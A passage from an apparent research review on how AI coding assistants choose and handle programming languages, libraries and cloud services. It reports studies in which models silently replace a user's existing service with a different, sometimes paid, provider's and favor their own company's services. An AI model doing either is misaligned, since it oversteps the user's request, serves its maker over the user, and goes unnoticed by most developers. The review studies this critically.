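Popularity explains only part of the difference. By the paper's count, Svelte and FastAPI each have about as many stars as Django and more than Spring Boot. But Django and Spring Boot are older, so people have had more time to publish tutorials and answers about them, which star counts do not measure. The Django prompt was also easier, because it let the tool use any front-end framework, while the other prompts prescribed one.

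The paper also reports results for eight further tasks, each with three possible stacks. Mainstream stacks needed one or two rounds of correction, and niche ones needed five to ten. The chart labels the mainstream stacks A and the niche ones C, but in the list of prompts, option A for the first task is a Rust stack and option C is Python with FastAPI, so it is unclear which stacks the numbers belong to.

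All these prompts named the stack, so the study measures only how well models use the stack they are given. It has no data on whether developers switch to another framework after ten rounds of correction.

### Competing Python libraries

Developers also choose between libraries that do the same job. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use some of these libraries better than others. The study sorted 170 Python libraries into 61 groups by purpose and set five tasks for each group. Each prompt gave a task and named one library from the group, and six models answered every prompt five times, for a total of 25,500 answers.

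Each program got a score from 0 to 100, the average of five scores. Another model, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored the code's correctness, efficiency and reliability. A formula based on the code's length and complexity gave the maintainability score, and a separate model rated readability.

In the paper's main example, GPT-4o had to write a script that reads a map file and converts its coordinates to a different system. Using the library GDAL, it wrote a working script that scored 90.28. Its script using Shapely scored 48.83. That script couldn't run because of stray brackets on line 34, and it also omitted part of the task and imported two unused libraries. The GDAL score is 84.9% higher, which is the basis for the claim in the paper's summary that similar libraries can differ by up to 84%.

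This figure comes from a single pair of scripts. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the same prompts, the difference was at most 20%. The stray brackets are a Python syntax error rather than a misuse of Shapely, and GPT-4o made syntax errors in 5.9% of all its scripts. The task suits GDAL, which can read map files and convert coordinates by itself, while Shapely works on geometric shapes and normally relies on other libraries for both steps.

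Large gaps were uncommon in the full study. The 170 libraries formed 188 pairs of rivals, which were compared on six models for a total of 1,128 comparisons. In 126 of these (11.17%), the difference was more than half a standard deviation, which the study counted as significant. Low scores often had little to do with the library. Among the 814 lowest-scoring programs, 53% did not do what the task required, and 16% misused the library.

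The better library also depended on the model in 86% of the 188 pairs. For example, GPT-4o did better with the database PostgreSQL, while Qwen3-Coder-Plus did better with the rival database ArangoDB. In the other 26 pairs, all six models did better with the same library. That would have happened in only about 6 pairs if a coin toss had decided each model's result, so a few libraries do seem to have a general advantage.

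This disagreement weakens the case for concentration, because the loop depends on most models pushing developers in the same direction. If half of all developers used an assistant that is better with PostgreSQL, the other half used one that is better with ArangoDB, and both groups followed their assistants, neither database would gain a lead. Differences in how well models use each library would concentrate use if one model dominated the market, or if most models did better with the more popular library. The second condition holds only slightly, since the library with more GitHub stars scored higher in 57.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

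The AI judge adds uncertainty to all these scores. It did not run the programs, so it could easily miss a call to a function that doesn't exist, especially in a library that its training data covered poorly. Its errors may therefore be largest for rare libraries. Two experts agreed closely about what was wrong with the lowest-scoring programs, but they could see the judge's explanations, so their agreement is not an independent check.

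Averaging the five parts also gives odd results. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to write correct programs, yet it had the lowest overall score of the six models because its many checks for bad input, which plenty of developers would want, lowered its maintainability score.

### How quickly skill levels off

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 open models on the same contest problems in twelve common languages. It used recent problems to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. The programs only read and printed text, so no model had to guess a function's name.

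OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1% of the problems in Python and 70.5% in Rust. It scored between 66% and 73% in ten of the twelve languages. The exceptions were Scala and C#, which is one of the five most used languages on GitHub. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did slightly better in Python, at 74.0%, but solved only 47.7% in Rust. So the gap between Python and Rust depends on how a company trains its model as well as on how much public code each language has. On these scores, a developer who uses GPT-OSS-120B would have no reason to avoid Rust.

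Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) included much rarer languages in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* They translated 227 hard problems into nine languages and gave the models each function's name and arguments. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, had their first stable releases in March and December 2024, after the October 2023 training data cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of hard problems that these two models solved on the first attempt.

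| Language | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 86.4 | 59.3 |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0 | 53.8 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2 | 52.4 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1 | 32.3 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

o3-mini's scores in Java and Haskell differ by only 2 points, although Java has 120 times as many repositories. Its scores in Haskell and Racket differ by 32 points, although Haskell has only seven times as many repositories as Racket. This suggests that o3-mini's skill levels off somewhere around 100,000 repositories. In the model of a growing lead, skill gaps should therefore add little to g when developers choose between established languages, and much more when one option is new or very rare.

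The results also support the explanation of the compile errors, and this test didn't have the problem of the missing function name. About two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, as were up to 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In most of the established languages, the share was below 10%. The models also did much better in Racket here than on LeetCode, where no model solved more than 21% of the problems.

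A large amount of public code also has a drawback. Much of it is old, so a model trained on years of NumPy code has learned from a lot of outdated code. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tracks functions and other public names in the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and reports that between 33% and 71% of these names changed over the versions it covers.

### Documentation, examples and error messages

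Users can't easily retrain a model, but they can put documentation in the prompt. A whole manual would be too long, so a search program usually picks out the relevant passages. *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) tested this with twelve little-known Python libraries and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The libraries were older than the model's training cutoff, but the model filled in only 10.5% of their missing function names correctly, compared with 91.5% for NumPy. It solved 28.5% of the paper's tasks without any added passages, 41.3% with passages from the library's source code and 44.8% with passages from its documentation.

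Documentation helped much less with hard problems in new languages. Giagnorio and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o's score from 1.0% to 2.2% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 6.1% in MoonBit. Five example programs raised the scores to 1.2% and 8.1%, respectively. Examples were slightly better overall, perhaps because they show the grammar in use. They reduced syntax errors by 15%, compared with 9% for documentation.

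One reason for these modest gains is that a list of functions does not explain how to combine them. *Learning from Execution* (2026) makes this point about companies' private libraries, and describes a system that runs the model's code and saves what it learns as guidelines for later tasks. Documentation can also be redundant. In small experiments with one of Google's cheaper models, *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions helped only when they added something the code did not show, such as an intended rule that the program did not enforce. A new library's developers might therefore do better to explain that all prices are in cents than to describe each function.

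Error messages from the compiler made a much larger difference in Li and Krishnamachari's experiment. It used Idris, a language with a very strict type system and about 2,300 repositories on GitHub. GPT-5 at first solved 22 of 56 exercises. The researchers then tried several kinds of help on the ones it had failed:

| Help | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests from the website, one round or five | 27 |
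| A guide to the model's own earlier mistakes | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

A compiler error shows the model which line is wrong and often which rule it breaks, whereas with a manual the model has to find the mistake itself. The model spent most of the rounds getting its programs to compile, and few needed much more work after that. The comparison with the manual is somewhat unfair, because the last method also gave the model many more attempts. But extra attempts alone probably don't explain the result, since the model solved no more exercises with five rounds of failed tests than with one.

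Better prompts had smaller effects. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods on 20 pairs of prompts for each model. Adding an example program that used the same library raised the average quality score by at most 5.4%, but narrowed the gap between rival libraries by up to 45%. Telling the model to think step by step also narrowed the gap but barely changed the scores. When two libraries had similar scores, adding an example could reverse their ranking. A library's maintainers could therefore influence whether a model uses their library or a rival better by publishing good examples for users to paste into their prompts.

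### Training a model on a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues also changed the training data, which makes their study the most direct test of the loop's first link. They collected 18,767 files of Gleam code and 3,609 files of MoonBit code, added the official documentation, and used this data to continue training Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model with 32 billion weights.

They had to start from the base version, which predicts text but does not follow instructions well, because this kind of further training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. To give the trained model this ability, they subtracted the base version's weights from those of Alibaba's instruction-following version and added the difference to the trained model's weights, which takes little computing power. The finished model solved 26.1% of the hard problems in Gleam and 32.6% in MoonBit, while Alibaba's instruction-following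 version had solved less than 1% in either language.

The ordinary version solved 33.0% of the same problems in Racket, so training on a few thousand files brought MoonBit almost level with a language that has over 50 times as many repositories. This is good evidence that public code raises skill. It also means that a model can learn a new language before the language becomes popular, if somebody deliberately trains the model on it. A company can do this for its own private language, but an open-source project depends on the large AI companies to include its code and give it enough weight.

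Models can be trained to use a library without any examples from users. Kadam's method generates practice tasks from the library's source code, runs the model's answers, and rewards programs that work and use the library economically. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 28.5% to 61.4%. On 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials, which were marked more strictly, the trained model solved 51.8% and the untrained one 21.4%. Training took 636 hours on a high-end graphics chip for each library, which a company could afford but a volunteer probably could not. Li and Krishnamachari mention an earlier project, MultiPL-T, that improved models' skill in rare programming languages by training them on synthetic programs that had passed tests.

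If AI companies routinely trained models on synthetic tasks for new libraries, the loop would hold those libraries back much less, because models could become skilled at using them before many developers adopted them. Newer general models seem to know more about obscure libraries anyway. On Kadam's test of function names, GPT-5.5 reached the 25% threshold for familiarity on nine of the twelve libraries, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached it on ten. That threshold is low, but Qwen3-32B scored below 20% on all twelve.

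### Agents in unfamiliar languages

The tests on LeetCode and in Gleam gave the model one attempt and no way to run its code. Coding agents can run their code and try again, which matters most in rare languages. Sharma and Chopra's *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on 80 simple problems in languages designed as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has no named variables or functions, and a Befunge-98 program is a grid in which execution can move in four directions. Models solved all 80 problems in Python, but with five prompting methods the best score in any of these languages was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98.

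In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then gave the same problems to six coding agents, which could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 now solved every problem in Befunge-98 and averaged 99.7% over four languages. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test that uses real Python projects, the same six agents scored within 7 points of one another.

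The best agents often avoided writing the strange language directly. In one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that printed a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all the tests. In Python, it could name things that Brainfuck leaves unnamed, such as the memory cell that holds a particular digit. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. JavaScript and Rust worked almost as well as Python for writing the generator.

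A strong agent can thus produce code in a rare language by writing a generator in a popular one. The developer then has both the generator and a program in the rare language that she may not be able to maintain. The agent would have less reason to write a generator for an ordinary language such as Erlang. The results show that a scarcity of public code no longer guarantees failure. However, the exercises were short and the languages have had public descriptions for decades, so the results don't show that an agent could build a large application in a language that appeared last month.

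Differences between agents affect the loop because people do not all use the best one. Someone with GPT-5.4 could choose an obscure language without losing much help on small tasks, while someone with a smaller, cheaper model would still have a strong reason to stay with Python. Extra runs did not close this gap. Opus 4.6 solved more problems when it could run its code more often, but Haiku 4.5 still solved almost none in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, even with unlimited runs.

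Working code helped some of the weaker agents much more than written advice did. Sharma and colleagues first gave the agents written advice explaining the strategy Opus 4.6 had used, and Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, as before. They then added a small library of Python functions for generating Brainfuck, without any solutions to the problems, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. Designers of a new language who want agents to use it should probably publish code that an agent can run and build on before they write a longer guide.

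## Language models choosing languages and libraries on their own

The tests of skill all specified which language or library to use. Many requests name neither, so the model has to choose, and skill alone doesn't determine its choice. A model might write Python and Rust equally well but start with Python every time, in which case Rust would gain no users among the people who leave the choice to the model.

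*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same 100 contest problems in four languages. Accuracy barely differed between Python, Java and Rust, but the models generally produced the least text in Python, which makes it the cheapest choice. They sometimes worked in Python even when the task named another language. On one OCaml problem, Alibaba's Qwen spent twelve turns on a Python solution before translating it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that frontier agents have also built chess engines in languages ranging from mainstream to legacy, so an inability to use other languages does not explain why assistants so often start with Python.

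In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) directly measured which languages and libraries models choose by default. They tested eight models released between November 2022 and November 2024, including GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Claude 3.5 and Qwen 2.5 Coder. They left out the standing instructions that companies add to their chat products, so the results describe the models rather than those products.

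### Libraries that the task did not need

The first experiment used 525 Python tasks with reference solutions. None of the task descriptions named a library from its reference solution. Each model answered every task three times, and the prompt required it to use at least one external library (one that does not come with Python).

Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries across all the tasks. The reference solutions use 34 in total, so the models' range was about as wide as the tasks required. Twist and colleagues, however, see it as a lack of diversity, since more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

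The models' use of NumPy, a library for calculations on large arrays of numbers, is better evidence of a habit. One task is to generate a few lists of random integers and calculate the mean of each. Python can do this without NumPy, so using it adds a dependency for a very small calculation. The models used NumPy on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. A task counts towards the 192 if even one of the eight models' 24 answers used NumPy. Individual models used it on 76 to 165 of the 305 tasks.

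The table shows how many of the 525 tasks three of the models solved with each library:

| Library | Reference solutions | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 220 | 314 | 371 | 206 |
| pandas | 232 | 254 | 255 | 210 |
| Matplotlib | 216 | 273 | 279 | 256 |
| scikit-learn | 98 | 88 | 95 | 87 |
| SciPy | 62 | 48 | 59 | 29 |

GPT-4o-mini and Haiku used the three most popular libraries more often than the reference solutions did, and the more specialised SciPy less often. A model counts as using a library on a task if any of its three answers used it, which inflates the models' figures and understates their shortfall in SciPy. DeepSeek-LLM used NumPy slightly less than the reference solutions did, but often on different tasks. A difference from the reference solution is not always a mistake, because most tasks have several good solutions.

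Twist and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with other prompts to check whether the instruction to use an external library had pushed the models towards NumPy. The same few libraries dominated when the prompt made external libraries optional or did not mention them. Their use fell clearly only when the prompt told the model to use Python's own tools unless it strictly needed something else.

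### Established libraries and their rivals

Twist and colleagues then compared the libraries the models favored with alternatives that were gaining GitHub stars faster. The figures for pandas and Matplotlib are shares of the 525 tasks. Those for Flask and Dask are shares of answers to two requests to start a new project, which each model received 100 times.

| Job | Models' favorite | Use | Rival | Use |
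|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with tables of data | pandas (2010) | 58% | Polars (2020) | 0% |
| Drawing charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% | Plotly (2013) | One task |
| Running a web server | Flask (2010) | 88% | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
| Spreading work over many computers | Dask (2015) | 52% | Ray (2016) | 16% |

The paper concludes that models favor established libraries over rising ones, but Dask does not fit this well. Celery, another rival, dates from 2009 and is older than Dask. It also has more stars, the study's own measure of popularity, yet the models used it in only 0.4% of answers.

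Stars are a poor measure of which library a model should have picked. Starring a project takes one click and does not require installing it, and people rarely remove a star when they stop using the project. An established library may also gain stars slowly because most of its users starred it years ago. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that downloads, the number of dependent projects, and the pace of contributions would give a fuller picture. The star counts also run to December 2024, while GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, so that model could not have learned from anything published about FastAPI in the three years between.

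The results for individual models suggest that models with newer training data choose newer libraries more often, but not consistently. GPT-3.5 used Flask for every web server. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data runs to July 2024, used the newer FastAPI in 48% of its answers and Flask in 39%. Haiku has the same cutoff as Sonnet but used Flask in 69% of its answers.

### Python for jobs that do not suit it

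In the second experiment, the models could choose the language. Across six collections of programming tasks, they used Python 90% to 97% of the time. Public code alone would not explain this, because JavaScript had almost as many contributors on GitHub as Python in August 2024. Twist and colleagues suspect that AI companies include extra Python in the training data or encourage its use in later training.

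*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity et al., 2026) offers limited evidence on the role of later training. It compares small open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. When a prompt carried a language label, the tuned models separated Python from the other language 12% more sharply on average, which mostly shows that they follow the label. On prompts without a label, the untuned models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 comparisons, often only faintly. It is therefore still unclear where the preference for Python comes from.

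The wording of the tasks probably also contributed. Two of the six collections began as Python exercises. In a collection built from comments in Java code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java for 54% of tasks and Python for 39%, although the task descriptions did not mention Java. Real requests also produce a wider mix of languages. In ChatGPT conversations where the user had not named a language, Python made up just over a third of the code, followed by Bash, C++, HTML and JavaScript, according to *WildCode Revisited* (2025).

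Twist and colleagues therefore made the test harder for Python. They asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects:

- a web server that handles many requests at once
- a trading platform that reacts with very little delay
- a library that runs tasks in parallel
- a command-line program for system-level work
- an application with a graphical interface that runs on several operating systems

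Python is usually slower at such work than C++ or Rust, whose compilers turn the whole program into machine code before it runs. The standard version of Python also lets only one thread (one of a program's parallel lines of work) run Python code at a time.

Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript was the most used in eight. The paper's 58% figure for Python is its share of these combinations, not of answers. None of the 4,000 answers used Rust. For the trading platform, six of the eight models used Python in at least 96% of their answers, and Mistral-7B used it in 53%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Python in 7% of its answers, Java in 63% and C++ in 30%.

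A developer could defend some of these picks because the prompts asked for initial code, and Python is a quick way to try out an idea before rewriting the program in a faster language. But the prompts also stated the need for speed, and a person who cannot judge whether Python suits the task may never do the rewrite. The study did not run the programs, so it does not measure how much performance users would lose.

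### Recommending one language and using another

In the third experiment, Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank the best languages or libraries for the same projects. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare this ranking with what the model had used in its code. The coefficient is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

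For the web server, GPT-4o-mini recommended Go first, JavaScript third and Python eighth. When it wrote code, it used JavaScript in 73% of answers, Python in 28% and Go in 2%. JavaScript ranks above Python in both lists, but Go is first of the three in the recommendations and last in the code. One pair of languages is therefore in the same order and two pairs are reversed, so the coefficient for these three languages is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33.

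The study's version also includes the nine languages that GPT-4o-mini recommended but never used, tied for last place, and adjusts for the ties. This raises the coefficient to about 0.31, which looks like mild agreement even though the top recommendation appeared in only 2% of the answers. None of the 40 coefficients for languages was statistically significant, but few would be with lists this short and so many ties. A direct count is easier to interpret. The language a model ranked first in its recommendations was also the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

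The models' use of libraries matched their recommendations more than the correlations suggest, so the mismatch mainly concerns languages. Only 9 of the 40 correlations were significant, and these showed moderate agreement. But for the database project, all eight models recommended the library SQLAlchemy first and used it in at least 99% of their answers. The correlations do not reflect this agreement, because the libraries a model used can only be ranked if it used more than one regularly. Seven of the eight models also mostly used the web server library they had recommended first.

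A model's language recommendation for a project therefore reveals little about what it will write in a separate request. A developer might be told that Go is best for her server, then ask for the server in a new chat and get JavaScript. Models follow their own recommendations much more often when asked for the ranking and the code together. When the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to list the best languages and then use the list, its trading platforms went from 100% Python to 100% C++, and the share of its web servers written in Go rose from 2% to 98%. Two other prompts that asked the model to think step by step about the language or to double-check its choice also helped. Across two models, five projects and all three prompts, the top recommendation became the most used language in 23 of 30 cases.

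This is probably because a model generates each fragment of text from everything before it, so a list that begins with C++ makes C++ code more likely. With the one extra sentence from any of these prompts, GPT-4o-mini also used Rust in most of its answers for the parallel library, though it had never used Rust before.

### When a familiar default helps

Python suits most people who ask for a short script. It is easy to read, it runs on nearly any computer, and beginners who get stuck can find plenty of answers online. Well-known libraries usually have active maintainers and work with other tools. Twist and colleagues add that sticking to them often makes the generated code more reliable.

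Defaulting to a familiar language can also protect users from a model's weaknesses in other languages. GPT-4o failed nearly every hard problem in Gleam, so if it had picked Gleam on the language's merits, it would mostly have produced broken programs. This reason for the default weakens as models become equally accurate in more languages.

The harm is a loss of variety across many choices. Models differed in which of two rival libraries they used better, but their default picks were more alike. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, the choices of nearly every pair of models were significantly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.54 for languages and 0.53 for libraries. Agreement was much weaker on the new projects, where only 16% of the correlations between models were significant. *BiasBusters* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a large Qwen model also tended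 to favor the same online services when they had to choose between equivalent ones. Where models agree, developers who accept their picks will not restore much variety by switching to another company's assistant.

### Whose services the code uses

A model's default choice can also favor a company. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Invisible Hand* how one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a voice-control script with missing variables. Gemini rewrote the script and replaced its speech tool, Dragonfly, with Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the same script and kept Dragonfly.

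The study tested seven models on 30 types of task that need an outside service or library, such as sending email or hosting a website. When the models wrote new code, Google was the most frequent provider, leading in 27% to 43% of the tasks, depending on the model. Google led partly because it has a service for 28 of the tasks, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 tasks that all three companies cover, most models favored Amazon more often than Google, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 favored Google. Microsoft did badly with every model.

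Market share does not explain Microsoft's result. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure 23%, but the models used Amazon in more than 30% of their hosting code and Azure in 2%. In the model of a growing lead, g would have to be about 8 to turn Amazon's 1.4-to-1 lead in market share into its 15-to-1 lead in the code. Popularity is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. All the new code was in Python, and Azure's customers may publish more of their code in other languages or keep it private. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues suggest that the way companies select and process training data also contributes.

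The models replaced a service the user was already using in 2.0% of 571,057 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 least often, at 1.4%. Most replacements happened when the model was debugging code or translating it from Python to Java. Some translations may have required a replacement, because a Python library does not always have a Java version. The rate was only 0.3% when the task was to add tests or new features. Google's services were the most common replacements, and the models most often removed Microsoft's.

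At 2%, a developer who makes fifty such requests can expect about one replacement. She may well miss it, because 87% of the participants in a test by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues accepted the code without noticing the change. Users can reduce the risk by telling the model which service to keep. On prompts chosen to include many that had triggered replacements, this instruction cut the average replacement rate from 30% to 10%. A request to answer fairly and objectively raised it to 44%, perhaps because it led the model to reconsider the service.

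### Newer models

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on 20 tasks for which several companies offer comparable services. It measured how often a model used the services of its own company or a close partner, then subtracted how often three models without such ties used the same services. This subtraction removes much of the effect of a service's general popularity, which *The Invisible Hand* could not do.

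Six of the ten models with ties to a provider significantly favored that provider. The largest excess was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services slightly less than the independent models did. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce this favoritism.

The bias grew when the models worked as agents writing ten-file projects, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When that model's first file used a Google service, Google also accounted for 90% of the provider choices in four later files whose tasks did not depend on the first. Comparison with the independent models shows that part of the preference is specific to particular companies' models. Catal and colleagues warn that this is not evidence of intent, since a company may train its models on more examples of its own products. The test did not cover replacing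 services in existing code, so it does not show whether newer models still do this as often.

Default library choices can change quickly from one model to the next. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, report that in one web project Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the database tool Prisma 79% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 always picked its newer rival Drizzle. This change is hard to explain by a simple preference for the tool with the most public code. Such defaults could still lead many users to the same tool, but it might lose them when the next model comes out.

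## Coding agents choosing tools inside real projects

When a developer asks a coding agent for a database, it adds a package to the project's manifest (the file that lists its dependencies), downloads the package, writes the code that uses it, checks that the code works and saves the result. If a chat assistant had suggested the package, she would have had to install it, paste in the code and check it herself, and she could have changed her mind at each step. Once the agent has added the package, replacing it takes extra work, and the longer she waits, the more code will rely on it.

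The models in the tests of default picks answered isolated requests, whereas an agent can also read a project's manifest and existing code. Using a library that is already there is usually easier than adding a competing one. Agents could spread their default picks faster than chat assistants do, or they could mostly repeat the choices people made when they started the project.

### What agents add to existing projects

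Pull requests give some evidence of which tools coding agents choose, because each one shows every line the agent proposed to add, and the project's maintainers then merge (accept) or reject it. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests written by five coding agents in 1,832 GitHub projects with over 100 stars. It counted imports, the lines that make a library available in one file, and new entries in the manifest.

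| Language | Pull requests | Imported an outside library | Added a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 38.1% | 0.1% |
| Python | 7,190 | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Go | 10,107 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| C# | 1,983 | 37.2% | 6.1% |
| All | 26,760 | 21.8% | 1.3% |

About 29.5% of the pull requests imported at least one library, counting those that come with the language, but only 345 added a dependency. By these counts, at least 94% of the pull requests that imported an outside library added nothing to the manifest.

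The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow range that chat models use. But much of this variety probably comes from the 1,832 projects the agents worked on, which use many different libraries between them. An agent that adds a page to a React website has to import React, even if it would have chosen something else. New dependencies are better evidence of what agents choose. These were also varied, with 1,119 different libraries among 2,128 additions, but much of that variety came from a few pull requests that created new projects. The libraries that agents added most often were largely for testing and checking code.

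The 1.3% figure is probably too low. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, analyzed the same collection of pull requests, including languages that Twist and Zhang left out. They found that agents made 53,277 dependency changes, of which 45%, or about 24,000, were additions. That is eleven times Twist and Zhang's count, from only 26% more pull requests.

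One possible reason is that Twist and Zhang's program could read only fragments of each file. In C#, every entry in the manifest has a label that identifies it as a package, and a Python requirements file lists only packages. In TypeScript and Go, the two languages with the lowest rates, a new entry can look like any other setting if the fragment leaves out the heading above the list. The nine TypeScript pull requests that the program counted added 95 dependencies in total, as we would expect if it mainly recognized complete new manifests. Singla and colleagues' count could also be too high, for example if they counted an entry that moved within a file as a removal and an addition.

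Even by the higher count, most pull requests add no new dependency. Twist and Zhang found about six additions in each pull request that had any. If the 24,000 additions were grouped the same way, about 12% of agents' pull requests would have added a dependency. So agents mostly keep the stack they find, and their preferences matter most at the start of a project. In the model of a growing lead, an agent's picks mainly affect the half of projects that are new in each round, while its work on older projects helps keep their technologies in use.

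These pull requests are fairly old. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the collection ran to August 1, 2025. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code only 459. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents added few dependencies partly because they had trouble installing packages, which may have changed since.

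Agents also add new infrastructure to existing projects. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests to files that define cloud resources, networks and access rights. Agents that disclosed themselves created new infrastructure at a rate of 34.0%, more often than people did. New infrastructure can involve a new choice of provider, even in a project whose language and framework are settled.

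### Vulnerable versions

Singla and colleagues compared how often coding agents and people choose dependency versions with known security flaws. For every dependency that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the new version had a flaw that was already public at the time. Agents chose such a version in 2.46% of 37,574 cases, and people did in 1.64% of 40,110.

In the study, agents introduced 924 flaws and fixed 826, a net increase of 98. People introduced 659 and fixed 1,975, a net reduction of 1,316. The difference in volume does not explain this gap, because 5.9% of people's removals and updates fixed a known flaw, compared with 2.8% of agents'.

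However, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge, people and agents may have had different jobs to do. The human pull requests contained an average of 9.6 dependency changes each, compared with 1.6 for the agents', so many of the human ones may have been planned upgrades. Bots may also have written some of the pull requests counted as human. In their own data, Barrak and colleagues found that bots wrote 32.9% of the pull requests that appeared to come from people, and that these bots mainly maintained dependencies. Bots that replace vulnerable versions would greatly improve the human score.

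A safe version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices, but in 37% of cases, reaching it meant moving to a new major version, compared with 13% for people's choices. Such a move may require changes to the project's own code. Agents were therefore often using much older releases, which would happen if a model used a version number from its training data without looking up the current one. Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. This is normally good practice, but it can keep an outdated version in place.

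### Open requests to Claude Code

The research company Amplifying tests which tools agents choose when nobody names one. It has a commercial interest in the results because it sells services that help makers of developer tools measure and improve how agents find and use their products (Amplifying, 2026). In its reports, it warns tool makers that they may become invisible if agents do not pick their products, which is also a reason to buy those services. But it publishes its methods and many of their limitations in detail.

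In the February 2026 study, Ong and Vikati collected 2,430 responses from Claude Code to 100 open prompts, such as "add user authentication", in four small starter projects. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool, and three models each answered every prompt three times in each project where it applied. Of the responses, 2,073 had an identifiable main pick. GitHub Actions, which builds and tests code automatically after each change, accounted for 94% of the picks in its category. Stripe accounted for 91% in payments, and the component collection shadcn/ui for 90% in its category.

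The most common single answer was custom code, meaning that Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of adopting a product. This accounted for 252 picks, or 12%. It was frequent in 12 of the 20 categories, according to the report's summary, but was the top answer in only three: feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users (69%), authentication (48%) and real-time updates (21%). Ong and Vikati rechecked 50 of the custom answers and judged about 80% to be genuine, so the true share is somewhat lower than 12%.

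Claude Code rarely or never chose several widely used tools, so a large user base and years of public code were not enough to make a tool its default. It never chose Redux, a library for managing data in web pages, in 88 picks, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. It also never chose the web framework Express, and it picked the testing tool Jest in 4% of cases, compared with 59% for its rival Vitest.

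When Ong and Vikati repeated a prompt three times with the same model and project, Claude Code picked the same tool each time in 73% of cases. Claude Code extracted the picks from its own responses, which could bias the counts.

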